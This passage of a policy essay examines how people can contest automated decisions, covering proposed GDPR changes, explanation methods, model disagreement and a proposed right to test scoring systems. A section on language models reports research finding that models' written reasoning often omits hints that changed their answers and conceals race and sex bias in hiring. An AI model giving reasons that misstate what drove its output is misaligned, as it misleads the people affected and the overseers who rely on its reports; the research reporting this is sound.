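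The Commission also wants to change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also weaken the test of whether an automated decision is necessary for a contract. Currently, the fact that a human could make the decision equally well can count against the controller, but under the proposal the controller could still call automation necessary.

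The member states have moved away from parts of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) found that an early Council text seemed to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22. A later draft again described a right not to be subject to automated decisions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

The most detailed guide to the Council of the EU's thinking is its draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The draft appears to replace the Commission's broad test for access requests with an "abusive intention" that the controller would have to demonstrate. It restates the Article 22 right on automated decisions but seems to keep the Commission's looser test of necessity. It also gives a new example of abuse, a request intended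 to adversely affect a judicial procedure. An employer might try to use this against a former employee who is already suing it.

Germany and seven other countries asked for more time on that draft, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from AAVIT, an industry association that welcomed the delay. The Council did not agree its position until 21 October, and the wording may have changed after June. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position.

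The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking* (2026), an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once Parliament has agreed its position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The current rules on access and automated decisions remain in force until the institutions pass a final text.

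### The case for limiting abusive requests

Some people misuse the right of access. In a German case, a man subscribed to an optician's newsletter, asked for his data 13 days later, and demanded €1,000 in compensation when the company refused. The optician pointed to reports that he had done the same to other businesses. Paying such a claim can cost a small firm less than having a lawyer write a reply.

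The company also struggles to prove what someone secretly intends, which is the Commission's reason for lowering the burden of proof. Supporters of the change can add that some requests are extremely broad. An employee who asks for every email that mentions her may keep a colleague busy for weeks removing other people's data from each message.

However, existing law already deals with the clearest abuses. In the optician's case, the Court of Justice ruled in 2026 that a request can be abusive if its purpose is to artificially create the conditions for a compensation claim. Bion explains in *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access* that a controller may point to publicly available information that the person has made a series of requests followed by demands for money.

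So the amendment would matter most in other situations, many of which involve people with a genuine dispute. The patient wanted dental records for a malpractice claim, and a worker might ask for shift records to show that her employer owes her for unpaid hours. Neither person's main concern is data protection. In countries where courts do not make the two sides exchange documents before a trial, an access request may be the only practical way to get such evidence.

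Mondaq's analysis, by contrast, calls the practical effect speculative, because a controller would still have to show that a request is unfounded or excessive before refusing it. That may reassure someone with a lawyer, but a controller that wrongly refuses a request at least gains time, and a person without a lawyer may give up.

### The drivers' cases under the proposed rules

Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute, a research centre linked to Europe's trade unions, tried to estimate what the Commission's proposal would do. According to Turki, they took four workplace cases that had ended in successful claims or action by regulators, including the Uber and Ola cases, and asked how each might have gone under the proposed rules.

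The researchers concluded that drivers who wanted to understand matching, pricing and ratings would have found it harder to get an answer. Uber could have argued that the drivers wanted evidence for an employment dispute and so were not using the right to protect their data. The drivers might have had to make narrower requests or go to court over a refusal. Narrow requests are difficult to write when the company has not revealed what it holds. For example, drivers could hardly have asked Ola for a "fraud probability score" if they did not know it had one.

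In the case of the deactivated drivers, Uber could have argued that it needed automated fraud detection to perform its contracts with them, even if a human could have made the same decisions. The researchers think this argument would have strengthened the company's position.

Uber would not necessarily have won even if automation had been necessary for the contract. The drivers could still have demanded human intervention and a chance to contest the decision under Article 22, and an explanation under Article 15. But Uber could lawfully have deactivated a driver first and had someone review his objections later, while he earned nothing.

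The study's results are predictions about the Commission's version, made by researchers from one side of the debate. Under the Council's June draft, Uber would have had to show that the drivers had an abusive intention. That would have been difficult because the drivers wanted to know why their work had changed, though the new example about judicial procedures might have given the company an argument.

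### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, organisations no longer have to rely on a contract, a law or consent to let software make a significant decision alone. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

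These safeguards apply only where there is no "meaningful human involvement". An asylum seeker whose caseworker read an AI summary of the interview would probably not benefit, because the caseworker made the decision. The Act also confirms that an organisation answering an access request need only make a reasonable and proportionate search.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Companies that provide such AI must have a plan for explaining, as far as technically possible, its results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, its training data. The Act also distinguishes affected persons from users and states as a principle that affected persons should be able to get a clear explanation.

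The duty to give advance notice, however, is owed to users. If a hospital buys software to help with diagnosis, the user may be the hospital, and the company that sold the software can meet its duty by notifying the hospital, without the patient hearing about it. South Koreans have had a separate right since March 2024 to ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions, but that right, like Article 22 of the GDPR, doesn't help when a doctor makes the final decision. The government has said that it will not impose fines under the AI Basic Act for at least the first year.

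## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

If software refuses a customer in the EU a phone contract, she can ask how different data would have changed the result. The answer may help her get accepted next time, but it will seldom show that the refusal was wrong.

### Changing the applicant or changing the decision

Suppose a bank refuses a woman's loan application and tells her that she would have got the loan with €300 more income a month. This is recourse, which means advice on what she could change about herself to get a better decision next time. Recourse takes the refusal as correct. To contest the refusal, she must argue that the bank should have approved the application she actually made.

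Sometimes the same sentence helps with both. If she already earns the extra €300, she now knows the bank has the wrong figure. But if her file contains someone else's unpaid debt, the advice leads her to look for a better-paid job when she should be disputing the debt.

Recourse advice can also go out of date. König, Fokkema and colleagues point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) that when many applicants follow the same advice, they change the data the lender later uses to retrain its model. The new model may then refuse people who fully followed advice based on the old one.

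### What a wrong decision means

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out what someone who contests a decision has to prove. They hold the decision-maker to its own standards. In a hypothetical case, a bank lends only to people with more than a 0.80 chance of repaying. Its software gives an applicant a 0.74 chance, so the bank refuses her. The framework compares three things:

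- The true fact is whether she would repay. Nobody can observe it on the day the bank decides. A decision that matches it is "normatively correct".
- The warranted decision depends on how often people with her true income, debts and other data repay. If more than 80% do, the bank should approve her, even if she later turns out to be one of the few who don't. This decision is "epistemically correct".
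- The actual decision depends on the software's estimate of that chance, calculated from the data the bank has recorded. The estimate, the data or both may be wrong.

Even with perfect estimates, the bank would refuse many people who would have repaid. If 0.74 is right, then 74 of every 100 people in her position would have repaid, and the bank refuses all 100. It accepted those errors when it chose its threshold. She may think 0.80 is too strict, but that is a dispute about the bank's values, which the framework leaves aside.

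Freiesleben and colleagues then rank the errors that someone might be able to show, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The decision does not match the true fact | She would have repaid |
| Epistemically contestable | The decision is not the one her true data warrant | Her real chance of repaying is above 0.80 |
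| Somewhere contestable | The model decides wrongly for some very similar set of data | It would wrongly approve or refuse someone much like her |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is off for some very similar set of data | It would give someone much like her 0.65 instead of 0.70, and refuse either way |

Only the top two give the bank a reason to reverse its decision. Most models get some cases wrong, so an error in a case similar to the applicant's is weak evidence that the decision about her was wrong.

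### Why common explanations prove so little

Three widely used methods explain a model by changing a person's data and recording how the output changes. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, tests many slightly altered versions of the person's data and estimates whether each item raises or lowers the score. Anchors looks for a short rule under which the model nearly always makes the same decision about similar people.

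An applicant can compare these explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues did so with the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 borrowers. One of their models refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. This looks absurd because a larger loan is normally harder to repay.

The model has probably made a mistake, but the mistake could be either refusing the smaller loan or being willing to approve the larger one. If the applicant complained, a bank could fairly reply that it should refuse both.

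The example is also extreme. The researchers chose the smallest such change they could find among all the refused applicants, and the model was right only 68% of the time, compared with about 70% for approving everyone.

According to LIME, asking for more money raised the same applicant's score. This is even weaker evidence, because a score can move in the wrong direction without crossing the threshold. If it rises from 0.60 to 0.65 when it should have fallen, the bank refuses the loan either way.

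The researchers took their Anchors example from a simpler model, which refused all 83 past applicants who had long loans and certain kinds of current account. By the researchers' rule of thumb, ten of these applicants had enough savings that they should have been approved. If that rule is right, the model wrongly refuses some applicants like these. The applicant whose case they examined was a good borrower, so that refusal was a mistake. But the explanation would have looked the same for a similar applicant who went on to default.

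Common sense can also be wrong. A lender may rightly approve an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old with identical finances, because only the 18-year-old can legally take on the debt.

### Evidence that can justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that go further: equally good models that give different predictions for the person, errors in the recorded data, and important facts that were left out of the model. The hypothetical loan shows how much each can prove. Each result below comes from a separate version of the case, because comparing models assumes that the applicant's data are correct.

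In one version, the bank trains two more models that are as accurate as the one it uses. They put the applicant's chance of repaying at 0.82 and 0.85, so both would approve her, while the bank's current model refuses her. Researchers call this disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity. If approval is the right decision, one of the three models is wrong about her, and if refusal is right, two are.

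This suggests that the refusal depended on which model the bank chose, but it does not prove that 0.74 is wrong. The minority can never include more than half of the models, so disagreement alone can never guarantee a chance of error above 50%. The bank may also have a good reason to prefer its own model, such as better results for self-employed people.

Three models are too few for a reliable estimate, and the bank or its critics must draw the models at random from those the bank could reasonably have used. If 98 of 100 such models refused her, showing only the two that approved her would be misleading.

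In another version, the bank has recorded the wrong income, and its model gives her a score of 0.83 once someone corrects the figure. This is stronger evidence that the refusal was wrong because, if the model is reliable, her true data warranted approval by the bank's own standard. The bank could object that the model may be wrong about her, but it would then have to explain why it trusts the model for everyone else. The result still doesn't prove that she would repay, since 17 in 100 people with that score would not.

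In the last version, the data are correct but incomplete. The applicant has a deposit at another bank that would cover the loan, but the software has no field for it. Nobody trained the model on such deposits, so it can't produce a new score that accounts for hers. She has to persuade a person that the deposit is enough reason to approve the loan. Of the evidence in all the versions, the deposit comes closest to showing that she would repay, although she could spend the money first.

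| Evidence | What it proves | What the applicant can get alone |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate models give 0.82 and 0.85 | The result depends on the choice of model | Nothing; someone must train the models |
| Corrected income gives 0.83 | The refusal was wrong by the bank's standard, if its model is reliable | Payslips and, through a right of access, the recorded income, but not the new score |
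| A deposit covers the loan | She is much more likely to repay than the model assumed | Proof of the deposit, but not the bank's agreement that it is enough |

Considering extra facts can make decisions wrong more often, on average, even when the predictions are as good as the facts allow. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that it cannot, but their claim is true at a threshold of 0.50 and can fail at 0.80.

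Suppose 100 applicants each have a 0.81 chance of repaying. The bank approves them all, and 19 default. The bank then learns a fact that divides them into 50 people with a 0.78 chance and 50 with a 0.84 chance. It now refuses the first 50, of whom 39 would have repaid, and approves the other 50, of whom 8 default. Its wrong decisions rise from 19 to 47.

The bank is still better off. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense if a default is four times as bad as a lost good customer, and with that weighting the weighted total of the bank's errors falls from 76 to 71. Extra facts therefore improve decisions if errors are weighted as the bank weights them, but they leave some good borrowers worse off. An applicant who volunteers a fact will usually choose one that helps her, and the bank will know this.

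### How often do good models disagree?

Disagreement between models matters most for people near the threshold. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a program that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess a prisoner's risk of returning to prison. They built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people. On average, two models agreed on 91% of them.

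So most people in this group could not have used disagreement to contest their result. Studies of other data, including records scored by the American program COMPAS, have often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their own requirements may have narrowed the choice of models. For example, they allowed only models in which progress in rehabilitation lowers the risk score.

They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, which would work like an automatic appeal. This policy wrongly labelled 28% of people who did not return to prison as likely to return, compared with 43% under the basic scoring model they built. But it missed 31% of those who did return, up from 17%. A bank that followed the same principle would use the applicant's 0.85, approve her, and bear the cost of any extra defaults.

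Other researchers would instead report the disagreement between models. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose a "conflict ratio", the share of comparable models whose output for a person is in the minority. For the hypothetical loan it is one in three. They argue that reporting the ratio could help developers meet the AI Act's accuracy requirements. But they would report it to deployers, so the bank would learn that comparable models disagreed about its refusal, while the applicant might not.

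A developer could also make the ratio look small by training all the models on the same sample of data. Frohnapfel and colleagues missed much of the disagreement when they did this, and found more when they varied the sample. Someone must also decide how close two models' accuracy has to be. Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, whereas Singh and Castillo's main comparison allowed a gap of one point.

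Models can disagree because of something as trivial as the random seed, the number that sets the training software's random choices. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that some patients' results depend on the seed. It also stresses that disagreement shows that a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. If a doctor or loan officer makes the final decision, a different score might not have changed it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research on the subject has generally not tested whether it would.

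### Enough evidence to demand a review

Someone who contests a decision may not need to prove it wrong at the outset. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and define contestability by the lower standard. The applicant who could have borrowed 1,382 but not 1,344 might meet that standard, because she has shown that something is probably wrong with the model.

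They also find that counterfactuals can expose discrimination, a use that Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. Suppose software rejected a job applicant called Kenji but would have accepted him if he had been white, with everything else unchanged. He can object whether or not he was the best candidate, because his complaint is about the reason for the decision, and the counterfactual is direct evidence of that reason.

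But Kenji needs the right counterfactual. It may be equally true that he would have got the job with one more year of experience, and an employer would much rather give him that explanation. Testing race and sex separately may not be enough either, because a model could reject an applicant who would have succeeded only if both were different. If each characteristic has one alternative, three characteristics give seven combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023.

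Counterfactuals can also help people identify a relevant fact that the model neglected. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that it would not have done so if he ate meat. The model has probably learned that vegans often lack iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the pattern may not apply to him. Without the explanation, he would have had no reason to mention his diagnosis. Even with it, he needs enough medical knowledge to see the connection.

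Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding wrong data. A woman whose bank has miscalculated her debts relative to her income will notice only if the explanation happens to mention that ratio. Showing her the whole record would be simpler and would let her catch other mistakes too. They recommend letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the software.

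The lower standard would help people who cannot get the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe. But someone who looks hard enough can find an odd counterfactual for nearly any model. If every one triggered a review, reviewers would spend much of their time on correct decisions.

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and so has a reason to listen. Huang and Grote expect the two sides to be adversaries, because an organisation that admits an error may lose trust or face a legal claim. Their view seems closer to the situation of a patient whose insurer saves money by refusing care.

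### When the deployer chooses the explanation

An organisation with many true explanations to choose from can pick the one that suits it. *Explanation Hacking* (2024) warns that recourse advice invites this, and recommends explanations that help people understand the decision instead. Huang and Grote reply that such explanations may not help someone like Kenji. He has grounds to object if the result would have been different had he been of another race, even if race wasn't the main reason for his rejection.

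Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether an auditor could catch a provider cherry-picking explanations. They call an explanation cherry-picked if another ranks higher by the provider's real criterion, such as changing the fewest items of data. In their experiment, a program produced ten possible explanations for each person in an income dataset. The imaginary provider avoided any that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship, but told the auditor that it chose the explanation with the fewest changes.

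The auditor had the model, the code and the stated criterion. The first ten explanations were all consistent with the provider's account, but eight of the first 100 were not. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten random cases would find no inconsistencies about 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). The affected person usually sees only one of the possible explanations.

The auditor did better when the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the person's real data, because this criterion produced fewer ties. But a provider could generate the explanations first and then announce whichever criterion selected the one it preferred. Hinns and colleagues therefore want providers to fix and publish their procedure in advance. Their experiment shows that the deception is possible but does not measure how often real companies attempt it.

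A deployer could also give a false explanation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how a company might build a second, simpler model to explain the one it uses. The explanation could then list low income as the reason for a refusal when income had no effect on the real decision. An applicant who corrected her income would be refused again and might conclude that the refusal was fair.

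### What people do with explanations

People may not prefer the explanations that help them most. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, asked online participants to act as career counsellors for students whom an employer had rejected for internships. The participants chose courses for each student to take before reapplying. Some rejection letters gave a counterfactual, such as the exact skills to improve. Others listed the factors that had counted most, as American lenders do when they refuse credit.

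Both kinds of letter led to about the same number of successful applications. When the courses in the counterfactual were slow to complete, participants who had the simple list found quicker routes. Those with a counterfactual tended to follow it, although it did not reflect the timetable. Showing two counterfactuals raised the success rate, but the plans were still slower than those based on the list. Even so, participants liked the simple lists least.

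The experiments concerned recourse, and every rejection was correct by design, so they do not show whether people can use an explanation to spot a mistake. In another user study, *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), only three participants openly said that they distrusted the AI or its explanations. That study assumed the explanations were accurate, and it recommended testing how easily people would be fooled by misleading ones.

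### When a language model gives its own reasons

Language models can write their own explanations, which may sound more convincing than a list of factors. But the model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described carrying the one.

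Another Anthropic team tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Developers have since replaced both models, and the rates for newer models may differ.

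Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found the same problem in simulated hiring decisions in 2025. They gave language models CVs that matched except for signs of the applicant's race or sex, along with realistic details about the employer. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this, so a rejected applicant who read it would have found only ordinary remarks about experience and skills.

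A stated reason can help someone contest a decision if it contains a claim they can check. If a model writes that an asylum seeker described one arrest, and the transcript records two, the applicant has found an error. But he cannot tell from the model's text whether the error affected its conclusion. The model might have reached the same conclusion without the error and given a different reason.

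## What does a person need to get a wrong decision reversed?

An asylum seeker who learns that his caseworker's summary left out one of his arrests can prove the mistake from the interview transcript. But the refusal stands until someone with the power to change it hears his argument, accepts it and acts on it.

### Five places where a challenge can fail

Stewart sorts the obstacles by what the affected person lacks. The Houston and Idaho examples below come from *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI.

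| What is missing | Example |
|---|---|
| Reasons | An employer rejects an applicant without saying why |
| Evidence | Houston's schools scored teachers with software that estimates their effect on pupils' test results, and trade secrecy at first kept the teachers from examining it |
| A forum | A social media company tells a user which post it deleted and when, but offers no appeal |
| Standards | The company allows appeals, but its reviewers follow no published criteria |
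| A remedy | Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace the formula that set care budgets for people with disabilities, and had not finished by 2026 |

The borrower whose credit report listed someone else's medical debt had the first four but not a full remedy, because the lender did not have to reconsider the loan.

### What 168 legal cases show

Most laws on automated decisions focus on reasons. Stewart thinks they neglect evidence, and collected legal disputes from 2012 to 2025 to see how much evidence matters. Stewart searched legal databases, regulators' enforcement records, academic surveys and news investigations, and found 168 cases from 19 countries in which an algorithm played a material part in a harmful decision.

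Stewart then graded each case. People had full access to evidence if they obtained the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. They had partial access if they saw only outputs or could infer a pattern from overall figures. Success meant a favourable judgment, a court order, a regulator's formal finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Leaving out 48 unfinished cases, the results were:

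| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Detailed explanations made little difference to whether people got a decision reversed. Among cases with access to evidence, between 92% and 94% succeeded whether the organisation had explained its decision in detail, vaguely or not at all. In four cases people received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four failed. The only success without evidence came in California in 2021, when public anger and pressure from legislators ended mass lockouts from unemployment benefits.

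All six cases that failed despite full access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. This suggests that evidence cannot help someone whose claim the law does not recognise.

"Full access" overstates the access in those six cases, however. Courts dismissed them before the companies had to hand over their internal records, at a stage when judges assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. In one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court relied on anti-terrorism law and did not rule on Section 230.

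### How far to trust the pattern

Stewart graded every case alone. When Stewart regraded 50 of them two weeks later, the answer on access was the same 94% of the time, which shows consistency but doesn't show that a second person would agree. The paper's case list gives slightly different totals, with successes in 94 of 101 cases with access and 1 of 14 without. The gap is just as wide, so these discrepancies matter less than how Stewart graded the cases.

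In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if people could make a specific claim, such as that the software penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they could say only that it was biased. But courts tend to dismiss vague claims anyway, so this rule would produce part of the gap even if access made no difference.

Some people lost because they lacked a forum as well as evidence. Of the 13 failures in the case list, three were claims by Uber and Lyft drivers that arbitration agreements kept out of court, and two were complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which took no action.

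The definition of success is also broad. It includes settlements, and a company may settle a weak claim because a trial would cost more. Idaho counts as a success even though the state has not finished replacing its formula. Amazon's decision to drop an experimental hiring tool also counts, although it followed an internal audit and no rejected applicant had to prove anything.

Strong cases are also more likely to win access. Suppose access has no effect on who wins. Of 200 cases, 100 are strong and succeed 90% of the time, and 100 are weak and succeed 10% of the time. Judges order disclosure in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones. People with access then win 82 of their 100 cases, and people without it win 18 of theirs. The gap is 64 percentage points, even though seeing the evidence changed no outcomes.

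Stewart accepts that the figures cannot show that access causes success. They also leave out people who never sued, perhaps because no lawyer would take a case without evidence. Stewart's main argument is that it is unfair for a claim to fail because the other side holds the evidence, rather than because the evidence is against it. That argument would hold even if the true gap were much smaller.

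Pi and colleagues describe people who challenged decisions despite missing evidence. When Idaho called its formula a trade secret, the people whose budgets it had cut argued that the secrecy denied them a fair chance to object. Houston's teachers made a similar argument, and both groups won settlements. Someone refused by a private bank could not make this argument, because constitutional due process applies only to public bodies.

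The quickest successes in that study came when the harm was obvious and the organisation had an easy alternative. In 2020 the UK government withdrew school exam grades that an algorithm had adjusted and used teachers' assessments instead. Pi and colleagues chose disputes that had attracted public attention, so a borrower whose refusal got no publicity should expect a slower response.

### A right to question the system

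Stewart proposes addressing missing evidence by giving people a right to rerun the system with different inputs. If an algorithm played a material part in a harmful decision, the affected person would have 30 days to request access to a test version. She could change items in her application, submit it up to 50 times, and see the score and rank each version would receive.

The organisation would have to use the version of the software that assessed her. If it had not kept that version, the law would presume in her favour. She would not see the code, the training data or anyone else's file.

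This differs from a counterfactual explanation because the affected person chooses what to test. A rejected applicant such as Kenji could ask about race directly. A defendant such as Eric Loomis could have tested how much his sex affected his risk score.

Stewart gives the hypothetical example of Maria, a 58-year-old engineer. An employer's software scores her at 0.42 and rejects anyone below 0.60. She tries four changes:

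| Change to the application | New score |
|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
| Name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 |

The first two results are good reasons to suspect bias. The last two are weaker reasons, because those edits change her qualifications as well as her wording. Spring Boot and REST are newer technologies than the ones on her CV, and an employer may have good reason to want them. Stewart leaves it to whoever hears the appeal to decide whether a change should have mattered.

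A test result would therefore not reverse the decision, but it could give Maria grounds for an appeal in which the employer had to justify the difference. She would have grounds if a change took her across the threshold or moved her rank by more than 15 percentile points. A smaller movement would be enough if she was already close to the threshold. Three or more changes that together fitted a known pattern of discrimination would also be enough.

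Even if the employer replied that a recruiter had made the final decision, it would have to explain why the score was so sensitive or, if the score had not influenced the recruiter, why it used the software.

The right would supply one of the three kinds of evidence. The woman whose bank had recorded the wrong income could enter the correct figure and see her new score. The right would not help the woman whose deposit had no field in the software, or show people how other equally accurate models would have scored them.

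It could also produce too many appeals. Stewart estimates, without giving the underlying data, that about 8% of changes would move a person's rank by more than 20 points. If each test independently had that chance, someone who ran 15 tests would find at least one such result about 71% of the time:

1 − 0.92¹⁵ ≈ 71%.

Someone who used all 50 queries would almost certainly find one, and the proposed threshold of 15 points is easier to reach. If the changes should not matter, each result reveals a real weakness in the software. But many people who found one would have been correctly refused, and reviewers would have to hear their appeals too.

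### Who could ask, and what could go wrong

Stewart would let people test systems directly in areas such as employment, credit and housing. In fraud detection and national security, where criminals could use the answers to avoid being caught, licensed representatives or regulators would run the tests. Companies that use AI for advertising or recommendations would have to publish only overall figures.

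Organisations may object that applicants would learn to fool the software. Stewart replies that 50 queries are far too few to reconstruct a system with dozens of inputs. Civil rights groups in the United States have tested landlords for discrimination since 1968 by sending pairs of similar applicants who differ in race or another protected characteristic. Stewart notes that this testing did not lead to the gaming some people predicted.

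Fifty queries are enough to find a single cut-off, though. If there are 1,000 possible incomes and a higher one always helps, a borrower can halve the range with each query, so she needs only about ten to find the lowest income that would have passed. The risk of cheating depends partly on how well organisations check what people tell them. Knowing the cut-off won't help her cheat if the bank checks payslips, but a job applicant could rewrite his CV to suit the software if the employer never verifies it.

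Applicants could also pool their queries, and a hundred of them would have 5,000 between them. Stewart wants software to flag groups that submit identical tests, but also wants people to share results to discover patterns. An organisation might therefore treat a legitimate campaign by rejected applicants as an attack.

The proposed limits also conflict. The paper proposes 50 queries for each decision but also mentions a limit of ten a month across all of a person's applications. Ten queries may not cover the standard tests for discrimination, which Stewart expects to take 10 to 15. If the monthly limit applied across employers, it would also raise a privacy problem, because someone would have to record where each person had applied.

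Organisations could also cheat, because a company would know which queries were tests, whereas a landlord doesn't know which applicants are testers. The company could make its software behave better during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars in emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced checks by regulators, records showing whether test queries go through the same process as real ones, and penalties if they do not.

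The test version returns only scores, which protects other applicants' data and most of a company's trade secrets, but Maria cannot use it to compare herself with real applicants. She might learn that her graduation year affects her score, but not how many people her age the employer has hired.

A final worry is that companies would reduce the right to a formality. Stewart thinks this is less likely than with written explanations, because a regulator can repeat a test and compare the results. Many people would still not know what to test, so Stewart suggests running a standard set of tests on request and reporting the results in plain language, with publicly funded help for complicated cases. Asking for the report would take about as much effort as ordering a free credit report. The scheme is only a design, and Stewart has not tried it with real applicants.

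### Rules, standards and government systems

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) describes four basic designs for a right to challenge a decision, based on two choices. The first is between a rule and a standard. A rule specifies the procedure in advance, including the notice, the deadlines and the form of a complaint. A standard establishes only that people may contest a decision, and leaves the details to later decision-makers, who may include the organisation that made the decision. The second choice is whether the law defines the grounds on which a person should win or provides only a procedure.

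American law lists what counts as a credit card billing error and sets deadlines for reporting and resolving one. According to Redo's *The Fair Credit Billing Act, and your warning*, a guide for merchants, a customer has 60 days from the first statement showing an error to report it. The card issuer must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

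Article 22 of the GDPR is closer to a standard, because it does not specify how the organisation must reconsider a decision or when the person should win. This makes it flexible enough to cover anything from a loan to an Uber driver's account, but it also means the driver may need a court to establish what a proper review involves. While he waits, he has no equivalent of the customer's right to withhold payment.

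Rules work best for errors that are easy to define, such as a charge that appears twice. A rule against software giving too much weight to a short credit history is harder to write. In Colorado's new law, the 30-day deadline for notices is a rule, but "commercially reasonable" human reconsideration is a standard, which the organisation will be the first to interpret.

Landau and colleagues make 17 recommendations for systems that US government agencies use, and several would make an appeal easier to win. They want agencies to keep records and old versions of their software, so that the same inputs give the same output when someone challenges a decision. Otherwise, whoever hears the appeal would examine a different system from the one that made the decision. Reproducing a decision could be difficult with a language model that answers the same question differently each time.

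Their recommendations would also let people raise facts that the software ignored. If the law promises medically necessary treatment, a patient must be able to use evidence the program never considered to prove that a treatment is necessary. Contractors could not use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge, and agencies would have to be able to stop using a system if people could not effectively contest its decisions.

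Landau and colleagues apply all this to software that only advises an official. Suppose a loan officer may approve only applicants who score above 580. If an applicant scores exactly 580, the officer signs the refusal, but the score determined the outcome.

Under the recommendations, the federal government would build on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Agencies therefore have no duty under that order to adopt the recommendations, but due process still applies to agency decisions.

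### Who has to prove what

In most disputes, the person who complains must prove that the decision was wrong, so missing evidence counts against her. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the organisation using the AI should instead have to show that its decision was fair and lawful.

Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and keeps no usable records. If all 1,000 complain and each must prove an error, the 100 wrong refusals stand. If the bank must instead justify each decision, it loses all 1,000 disputes, including the 900 in which it was right. The bank can avoid losing those 900 by keeping proper records, whereas the applicants cannot produce records that the bank never kept.

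The law could also shift the burden of proof to the organisation on a single question. The Amsterdam court expected Uber to prove that humans had really decided to deactivate its drivers. Stewart would presume that an algorithm mattered to a decision unless the organisation showed otherwise.

Lenders in Colorado are arguing over what such proof should look like. AFSA's *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules* (2026), from a lenders' association, objects that one draft test focuses on whether a person independently reviewed the case. It says the decision often follows from a fixed policy, such as a rule against lending to people with a recent bankruptcy or a score below a minimum.

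The bankruptcy example is persuasive because the bank would have refused the applicant whatever its software predicted. The minimum score example is less persuasive. If a bank automatically refuses everyone below a certain score, then by Landau and colleagues' reasoning, the score determines the decision.

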